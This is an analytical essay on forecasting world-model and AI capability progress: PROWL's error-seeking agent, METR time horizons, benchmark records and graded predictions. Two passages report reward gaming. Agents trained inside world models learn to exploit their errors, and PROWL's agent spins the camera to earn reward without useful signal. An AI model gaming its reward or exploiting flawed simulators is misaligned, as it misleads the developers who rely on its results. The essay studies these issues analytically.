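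One defence is to restrict the agent. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4 for moving too far from the behaviour in the recordings, although this also discourages the agent from finding strategies that no human player used. They also trained its predictions on a representative sample of play, since training on selected successes could have made the rollouts too optimistic.

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a project from Odyssey, tries to repair the model instead. An agent played the actual *Minecraft*, although Air Street Press describes it as playing a learned version. The world model received the same actions and predicted what would happen, and the agent earned more reward the further the prediction was from the real result. The world model then trained on the cases it predicted badly, mixed equally with ordinary recordings, and the agent searched for new failures.

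The agent soon learned to spin the camera quickly, which produced large errors but taught the model little about how the game works. A stronger penalty for departing from normal play stopped this.

To separate the effect of the search from the effect of extra training, Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same amount of training on play from an agent that wasn't looking for errors. On three kinds of task new to the model, the error in predicted motion was 28.2 before the extra training, 25.6 after the ordinary extra training and 24.6 with PROWL. The search therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of the improvement in motion. It accounted for about 70% of the improvement in the latents, but that improvement totaled only 3.5%.

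Those gains are modest and come from a single run of each version in one game. Güzel and colleagues measured prediction error, but they didn't train agents inside the repaired model to see whether the agents still learned to exploit it, which is what someone using it for training would most want to know.

The method also needs a real environment to check the predictions against. *Minecraft* provides one at almost no cost, but a robot that searches for surprising outcomes in a real kitchen will break things. Developers could begin in a conventional simulator, though the world model might inherit that simulator's faults.

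### Deployments and demonstrations

In February 2026, Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3. The model generates camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars rely on. Engineers can choose the car's actions, rearrange the scene and set the weather with a text description, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. The examples include situations a test fleet would rarely or never meet, such as a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

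Waymo's decision to use the simulation is evidence that no benchmark provides, because Waymo can compare the simulation with its own driving records. But Waymo and Google DeepMind belong to the same parent company, so the decision is weaker evidence about the market than an outside customer's would be. The public examples show what Waymo can simulate, but not how often a simulated near-collision ends as it would on the road. For an elephant or a tornado, there may be no real recording to compare with.

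Google DeepMind has also shown SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, acting in worlds generated by Genie 3. The demonstration shows that SIMA 2 can navigate these worlds, but it doesn't measure whether practicing in them makes the agent better at anything else. The available actions also limited what an agent could practice. Hafner and colleagues found that Genie 3 accepted only camera actions and a single general "interact" button, which were too few for their *Minecraft* tasks.

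Google DeepMind's demonstration of Genie 4 with a robot is the same limited kind of evidence. To turn it into a test, the company would have to publish how often the robot succeeded with and without Genie 4, and how many attempts it made.

### How accurate each use has to be

Game designers can tolerate the most errors. A designer testing whether an idea is fun can ignore a changing wallpaper pattern and restart if a door vanishes. But the controls have to respond at once, and the world has to last long enough to try the idea. Dreamer 4, which succeeded on 14 of 16 tasks, may already be good enough for short trials of a few game mechanics. A finished game is harder, because players expect a house they built to still be there when they return.

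For a simulator to rank robot controllers correctly, its errors must affect them all about equally. Suppose two controllers succeed 60% and 50% of the time in reality, and the simulator halves both figures to 30% and 25%. The ranking is still correct, but the tester needs about 640 rollouts of each controller to tell them apart, compared with about 200 real trials. This is often manageable because rollouts are much easier to run in large numbers. But if the simulator handles slow movements well and fast ones badly, it may rank a fast controller below a slow one that is actually worse, and more rollouts will only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

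Vehicle safety testing includes two jobs with very different requirements. Looking for faults is the easier one, because engineers can check whatever the simulator finds. In the Veo study's simulations, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and another closed a laptop that had scissors on its keyboard. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. They published examples but no rate, so it is unknown how often the simulator raises false alarms or misses dangers. Even an unreliable simulator can be worth using, though, if it finds faults nobody had thought of.

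Estimating how often a car will crash is far harder. Suppose a car would crash in 1 of every 10,000 difficult encounters, and the simulator wrongly shows a crash in 1 of every 100. A million simulated encounters would contain about 100 correct crashes and 10,000 false ones, so the estimated crash rate would be roughly 100 times too high. Missing real crashes is more dangerous because nobody investigates a crash that the simulator didn't show. Running more simulations doesn't help with either problem. Completing 30,000 simulated encounters without a crash would give 95% confidence that the car's crash rate was below 1 in 10,000, but only in the simulator.

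These requirements can be met at very different dates even if progress is smooth. If a simulator gives the wrong outcome in 20% of cases and that rate halves every year, it will reach 10% after one year, 1% after a little over four years and 0.01% after about eleven. If a game studio needed the first rate, a robot maker the second and a car company the third, they would adopt the simulator over a span of ten years. The real dates also depend on which errors become less common fastest. Better memory would help games most, while robots would benefit from better prediction of contact, which current models are still poor at.

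## Why early growth is hard to judge

A simulator whose error rate halves every year would satisfy game studios first, then robot makers, then car companies, but the halving would have to continue for eleven years to satisfy all three. Growth that looks steady at first can speed up, slow down or stop, and forecasters can seldom tell which from the first few measurements.

Exponential growth multiplies a score by the same factor in every period. No score can keep doing this on a test with a maximum of 100%, so forecasters often fit a logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and then levels off:

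y(t) = K / (1 + b e^(−rt))

Here y is the score after t periods, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and b sets the starting point. Suppose a model scores 1% on a memory test and its score at first doubles, or nearly doubles, each period. Three curves fit that description:

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Logistic, ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
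| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% | 25% |
| 8 | Impossible | 72% | 35% |

The curves stay close together because a logistic curve's relative growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so the ceiling K has little effect until the score y is a substantial fraction of it. At a score of 7%, the relative growth rate has fallen to 93% of its initial value if the ceiling is 100%, and to about 83% if the ceiling is 40%.

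After three periods, the three curves are at most 1.2 points apart, a gap that sampling error easily hides. On a 100-item test, a true score near 7% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A forecaster would need about 6,000 items to distinguish the two ceilings from the third score alone. With 100 items, the difference becomes clear only around the sixth period. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the forecaster already knows the starting score and the initial growth rate.

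METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that language models can do. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to this data, partly because when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It fits an exponential instead, since it has seen no slowdown. The exponential describes past growth well, but the early part of a logistic curve wouldn't show much of a slowdown either.

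### Epidemics and new products

Epidemiologists also found early growth hard to judge in 2020. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. In the model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. If few enough leave, cases peak and then fall. Otherwise, cases grow more slowly but keep growing until the virus runs short of people to infect.

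The model fit the past data well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, about three weeks after the data ended. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, which may have changed the outcome. Forecasts of AI progress have a similar weakness, since developers who see their progress slowing will look for a new method.

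With the model's typical values, the epidemic only narrowly keeps growing. Infection added 42.5% a day to the number of cases when nobody was confined, and recoveries and deaths removed 2.1%. People entered confinement at 6.2% a day and left it at 0.7%, so about a tenth of them would be outside in the long run. Growth would then settle at 0.425 × 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.062) − 0.021, or about 2.2% a day. Cases that had doubled every 1.7 days would double every 31 days, which looks on a graph like a curve levelling off. If people had left confinement at 0.3% a day instead of 0.7%, the epidemic would shrink by the same formula.

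Even perfect data can leave early forecasts uncertain. When Castro and colleagues generated such data from an epidemic model, fits to the growth phase still allowed widely different futures, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. They conclude that forecasters can confidently give only the probabilities of different outcomes. They also point out that a logistic curve can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping, because the curve has a built-in ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to benchmark scores likewise assumes a plateau before looking at the data.

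Research on new products bears more directly on adoption events. Marketers often use the Bass model, in which sales depend on how many potential buyers remain and on how many people have already bought:

dN/dt = (a + cN/m)(m − N)

A diffusion model describes sales growth using the number of buyers so far, the eventual total, the tendency to buy independently, and the influence of earlier buyers. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that early fits tend to put the eventual total close to the number of buyers in the latest data. For twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the observed number of buyers raised the estimated total by about 5%, so the predicted plateau kept rising with sales.

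Early estimates were also biased in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right. In realistic conditions, the estimated total could be 20% too low and the influence of earlier buyers 30% too high. If 50 million people would eventually subscribe to a service for generated games, an early fit might predict 40 million. More flexible models didn't solve the problem, and in tests on six innovations they made the estimates drift more.

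A forecaster can't correct for this by adding a fixed percentage. A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether adoption is concentrated early or late.

### Scaling curves that bend

Plotting progress against compute avoids some of these problems, but scaling curves can bend too. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With a single bend, it can be written as

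L(x) = L₀ + A x^(−a) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

The first part of the formula is an ordinary scaling law. The curve bends around scale d, f determines how gradual the bend is, and c is the amount added to the exponent afterwards. The formula can describe curves that ordinary scaling laws can't, including sudden improvements in arithmetic.

Whether a forecaster can see the bend coming depends mainly on how sharp it is. Suppose x is compute, c is 0.3, and the bend is sharp (f = 0.25). At a tenth of the compute where the bend occurs, the gap above the floor is less than 0.001% smaller than the ordinary law predicts, a difference too small to measure. At ten times the compute of the bend, the gap is half what the ordinary law predicts. With a gradual bend (f = 1), the gap is about 3% smaller at a tenth of the bend's compute, so careful measurements might detect the difference.

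A forecast can therefore fit past results well and still miss a sharp bend. The forecast also depends on which results the forecaster fits, and in the Rubik's Cube experiment this choice led to two very different forecasts.

### The choice of starting year

Language models have a longer record than world models, yet their growth rate still depends on where the forecaster starts counting. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods:

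| Data used | Doubling time | Growth over two years | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 13 times | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 times | About 300 hours |

Thirteen hours is less than two working days, while 300 hours is more than seven working weeks. The uncertainty within one row is also large. For data since 2023, the 95% range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth by a factor of 23 to 113 over two years.

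A trend fitted to the longest period uses the most history but mixes different eras and tests. METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks, so it combined their old results with the newer ones. A trend fitted to the shortest period reflects current methods but uses fewer models, so a couple of unusually good ones can make it steeper.

A short record isn't always misleading. In March 2025, METR suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. Only six data points supported the idea, according to a commentary called *METR Time Horizons*, but later results agreed with it. The commentary still predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't expand as quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling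 time of about four months for later readings, a rate at which a horizon grows 64-fold in two years.

Changing the tasks altered the trend even when the starting year stayed the same. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The two fits also used slightly different sets of models.

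Other sources of error affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every model's horizon doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate would change if the error were larger for hard tasks than for easy ones, for example because METR had recruited better people to attempt the hard ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data.

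The latest horizon is often the least certain, because the best models can already complete nearly all the tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but at just over 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. In another check, the analyst counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This raised the model's success rate but lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Estimates from a benchmark for world models would become similarly uncertain once most models could remember a room for as long as its longest test.

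The starting year also affects claims of a trend break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the real figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

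### Following world models over time

World models have few releases to plot. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so fitting one to the last three Genie models would leave no data to test it against. Developers could add points by publishing scores for versions saved during training. Outsiders could test models from several companies on the same cases, though differences between companies would add noise. Testers also need continued access to old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its first series, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

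Most independent testing covers open models. Xu, Sui and colleagues compare seven benchmarks for interactive models, including their own. Five tested no closed models, and the other two tested two each. Genie 3, a closed model, is far ahead of the open models at stopping players from walking through walls, so a trend based on open models could miss a threshold that a closed model had already crossed.

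Leaving out unreleased models can also hide a change in pace. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen little lasting change in pace, apart from one step up. Adding the internal models made the acceleration visible. Infobae reports that including them raised the estimate from 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

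The practical remedy for closed systems is to give an outside group access under agreed terms. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and had the right to disclose whether the company had removed evidence that METR's findings depended on. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. For world models, a smaller request might achieve more. A developer could let outsiders run a fixed set of sessions on every major internal version, and publish the scores with the date each version finished training. This would reveal little about how the model works.

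Definitions change from one announcement to the next, as the various limits quoted for the Genie series show. A test of returning to a room after different absences would give a steadier measure, and METR's formula for tasks suggests how to score it:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the room is right after an absence of t seconds, h is the absence at which that chance falls to 50%, and β is how steeply it falls. If a model restored the room 90% of the time after 10 seconds and 60% of the time after 30, h would be about 38 seconds. An absence of about 16 seconds would still give an 80% chance. These numbers could be compared across models if the tester fixed in advance what counts as "right", for instance that every door and large object is in place and has the same colour.

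New benchmarks also arrive faster than new models. Guo, Wu and colleagues cite three suites for memory or visual reasoning released between June and August 2026. A new test may be better than the old one, but switching to it interrupts the series of comparable scores. To link the old and new scores, testers can run several old models on the new test and several new models on the old one. If the models keep roughly the same order and spacing on both tests, a forecaster can convert the old scores. If not, it is safer to start a new series. Most of the benchmarks that Xu, Sui and colleagues compare also use clips of about 5 to 10 seconds, which can miss problems that appear later in a session.

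Selected demonstrations can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. If one model stays stable for two minutes in 10% of sessions and its successor does so in 60%, their launch videos may still look equally impressive. Viewers could usually tell the two apart if outsiders chose the opening scenes and the company published its first ten sessions with each model, good or bad. On average, one of the first model's sessions would be stable, compared with six of its successor's.

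Even a real improvement may have little to do with scale, as the small Rubik's Cube model trained on sticker colours showed. To separate gains from scale and gains from better methods, a developer can train four models, using the old and new methods at both a small and a large compute budget. If the old method scores 40 with the small budget and 48 with the large one, while the new method scores 52 and 60, extra compute adds 8 points and the new method adds 12. Few companies will pay for a second large run just for this comparison. They can still compare the methods at several smaller sizes, though some improvements shrink as models grow.

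An outside group with access to the company's records can sometimes do this without training anything. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

### Too early or too late

A forecaster who waits for clear evidence may get very little warning. Suppose an application requires a score of 50% on the memory test described earlier. The curve with a 40% ceiling never reaches that score, while the curve with a 100% ceiling reaches it after about 6.6 periods. With 100 test items, the forecaster can tell the two curves apart at around period six. If each period lasts six months, that leaves less than four months to prepare. With 1,000 items, the forecaster could tell them apart by the fourth or fifth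 period and would have roughly an extra year.

Even specialists can be late to recognize growth. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. With world models, a game studio that recognizes growth late might lose a year to a competitor, while a safety regulator might find that companies already rely on simulated tests that nobody has checked.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues against calling a threshold too early. He says benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is much messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This evidence is useful because it comes from actual work, but four months at one company is a very short record.

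METR's latest tests give his argument some support. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's update, models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. World models could show a similar gap, improving quickly on puzzles with a known answer but slowly on tasks in a cluttered kitchen.

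A false alarm can waste money and make people less willing to believe the next warning. It can also be dangerous. If a maker of delivery robots wrongly believed its simulator was good enough and stopped testing on real streets, its robots could injure pedestrians.

The right time to act therefore depends on the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of acting when the threshold isn't near and M the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the threshold is above

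F / (F + M)

Suppose a games studio can spend $2 million on tools for generated worlds. It would waste that money if the technology stalled, but it would lose $8 million if the technology arrived and it wasn't ready. The studio should spend the money if it thinks the technology has more than a 20% chance of arriving. If ending street tests too early would cost the robot maker 50 times as much as ending them too late, it should keep testing until it is about 98% sure that the simulator is good enough. If both companies read the same evidence and agreed on a probability of 50%, the studio should buy the tools and the robot maker should keep testing.

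Castro and colleagues recommend acting strongly and early against an epidemic, because infections multiply during any delay and a slowdown doesn't prove the disease is under control. That advice suits cases where delay does serious harm and acting takes fairly little effort. It applies to some preparations for better world models but not to replacing a safety test that works. The robot maker could begin by also running every street test in the simulator and recording how often the results agree. This would cost little if progress stalled, and it would give the company its own measurements of how quickly the simulator was improving.

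## What past AI trends and predictions teach

To decide when to act, the games studio and the robot maker need to estimate how likely world models are to reach a threshold. World models have too short a record to provide this estimate, so a forecaster has to use base rates from other cases, meaning how often similar abilities improved quickly and how often similar predictions came true. These base rates are reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble world models.

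### How quickly hard tests fell

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. Some can take experts weeks to solve. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then showed GPT-5 Pro leading by a single problem, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the record from 19% to 31%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the maximum score.

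| Model | Released | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the test's launch | July 2025 | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6%, on a corrected set |

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the July and March scores, would have reached about 79% by September, so the last jump is less of a break from the trend than it looks. Corrections to the test may explain some of the remaining increase. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 of the original problems and removed seven. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the first version.

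GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on FrontierMath show no sign that OpenAI's access to some of the problems helped. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 problems Epoch AI used for testing, along with their solutions, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, which Epoch had held back.

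ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Less than six months later, in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would therefore credit the model with gains that came from those features.

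ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it learned to finish the games. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

These two cases show that a score near zero is weak evidence that a test will stay hard. The same caution applies to the low scores of the open world models that nearly always let players walk through walls. But both tests are well known partly because models mastered them so quickly, so they make such rapid progress look more common than it is. Beating a test also doesn't mean a model can solve harder problems in the same field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave models 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each, and Astra solved two (3%).

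### The faster trend after 2024

A single test stops distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

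That is a trend break, though its size and date are uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the 90% range for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI's later fit gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted. METR's time horizons also lengthened faster after 2024.

The index gives the GPT-2 comparison less support than it seems to. Its data start after GPT-3, so it can't show whether the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a trend break. The break it does show came almost four years after GPT-3 and roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering. If January 2026 corresponds to the release of GPT-2, as Cameron proposes, the equivalent break would come in early 2031, which even as a rough guide is much later than "soon" suggests.

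Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five tries to submit working code, without outside tools, and there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

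World models could have an index too. For its mathematics measure, Epoch estimated each model's ability, θ, from its answers to individual questions, using

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The method can place models on one scale even if they took different tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap. WorldRoamBench and WBench share too few models for this so far.

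### Why video may not follow

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have sped up. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a training run needs a million attempts. If checking a program takes one second, 1,000 computers can check them all in about 17 minutes. If a robot takes a minute to try to lift a bottle, ten robots need about ten weeks, not counting the time to put the bottle back between attempts.

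An accurate world model could stand in for the robots, but it would first have to predict physical contact well. Until then, a speed-up like the one in language models is more likely on puzzles and games, where a simulator can supply the right answer.

Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% at its low effort setting and 62.7% at its highest. More effort didn't always help, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. A language model can take minutes on a proof, but a live world model has to finish each frame in a fraction of a second. Developers could train a fast model to imitate a slower one, but they would probably lose some quality.

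Astra succeeded in ARC-AGI-3's games without generating any video. As it played, it planned using written notes on each game's rules, positions and planned moves, which ARC Prize describes as compact symbolic world models. If language models learn to do this in realistic settings, some tasks intended for generative world models may not need them. This is far from certain, because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike realistic settings such as a street.

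### Forecasters who aimed too low and too high

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. In late 2025, it asked them what AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress, as it had found on three earlier benchmarks.

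A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means the model solved five. With so few problems, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but this result can't show by how much.

A group more enthusiastic about AI made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

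| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, not Tier 4 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

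Flaws in the test may partly explain the one benchmark forecast that was too high. OpenAI later audited 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82 problems, were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would have scored about 84%. Forecasts of world-model benchmarks should allow for the same risk, especially when an AI judge does the scoring.

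The worst forecast was for revenue, which these forecasters underestimated even though they were more optimistic about AI than most people. Evidently, adoption can exceed expectations even when forecasts of ability are good.

The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction with AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

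The 65% depends on how the project averaged its results. The median for individual predictions was 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. The original forecast's published graph of AI's time horizon on coding tasks also contained an error. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it. The project graded itself, which calls for some caution, but it could grade the forecast only because it had committed to numbers and dates.

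One bad input can spoil an otherwise careful forecast. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to improvements of 3.7 times and 243 times. Her estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task. A forecaster who took Scardecchia and Yang's sevenfold saving on robot videos as typical of all world models would also be generalizing from one narrow case.

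### What became of earlier claims about video and robots

OpenAI introduced the first Sora in February 2024 with *Video generation models as world simulators*, which presented larger video models as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. Eleven months later, that model did badly on Physics-IQ. The claim was about where scaling would lead and had no date, so this result doesn't refute it.

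OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora the GPT-1 moment for video, because simple behaviours such as object permanence had emerged as training scaled up. OpenAI described Sora 2 as "what we think may be the GPT-3.5 moment for video", according to AI News Today's *Sora 2* (2025). Peebles was less cautious in his conversation with Sequoia Capital, where he spoke of having hit that moment. Language models took 53 months to get from GPT-1 to ChatGPT, and OpenAI was suggesting that video had made comparable progress in 19.

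Sora 2 powered a social app that was at first invitation-only, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). By 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch, Sora was no longer available. The comparison with GPT-3.5 therefore failed as a prediction of adoption, since ChatGPT is still running four years after its release. It can't be graded as a claim about ability because OpenAI named no test. The withdrawal doesn't show that the model was weak, since a company can withdraw a good model for reasons of cost or strategy.

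In June 2026, the investment firm Activant Capital was still asking about an earlier stage, in *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026). Hawke put world models in the GPT-2 era that same month.

Robotics has a similar history. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the ChatGPT moment for robotics was coming, and a year later that it had arrived. Yet in 2026 his colleague Liu still described such a moment as near. Nobody at Nvidia seems to have defined it in terms of robots sold, tasks completed or anything else an outsider could count.

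The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. Of these, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The report judges that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and this happened later than predicted.

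Two of the State of AI Report's failed predictions concern generated games. The 2024 edition expected a game built around generative AI to achieve "break-out status" within a year. The 2025 edition expected a real-time generated game to become the year's most-watched title on Twitch, the streaming site. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the top five titles up to 1 September, led by *League of Legends*, and none was a generated game. The Twitch forecast set a very high bar, so its failure is weak evidence about whether such games will find an audience. Two misses are also a tiny sample, compatible with a success rate as high as 78%.

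Pessimistic predictions have been wrong too. The 2024 edition also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. The authors graded as a hit their 2021 prediction that agents using transformer world models would surpass people in large, rich games. They did so because two systems had made "progress in this direction", which sounds more like a partial success.

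None of the report's nine open forecasts for 2027 concerns video, games or world models. A question on a public forecasting platform would be more useful than a yearly prediction, because forecasters can update its probability with each new model. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, takes some of its questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket and compares the systems' answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The earlier question about a physics score of 80 on VBench 2 would suit any of those three platforms.

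### Updating on new evidence

These records don't add up to a single base rate. Two hard benchmarks fell in little more than a year, but both game forecasts failed. A forecaster still has to start somewhere and then adjust, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a threshold is near / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a threshold is near, which is odds of 0.25. A company then releases a flawless two-minute demonstration. The forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if a threshold is near and a 50% chance if it isn't. The forecaster multiplies the odds by the ratio of those chances, 1.6, which raises them to 0.4, a probability of about 29%.

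Now suppose that, instead of the demonstration, an outside group reports that a live model can correctly restore a room after a minute out of view. If such a report had a 50% chance of appearing with a threshold near and a 10% chance otherwise, it is five times as likely in the first case. If we start again from a 20% probability that a threshold is near, the report raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.25 and the probability to about 56%.

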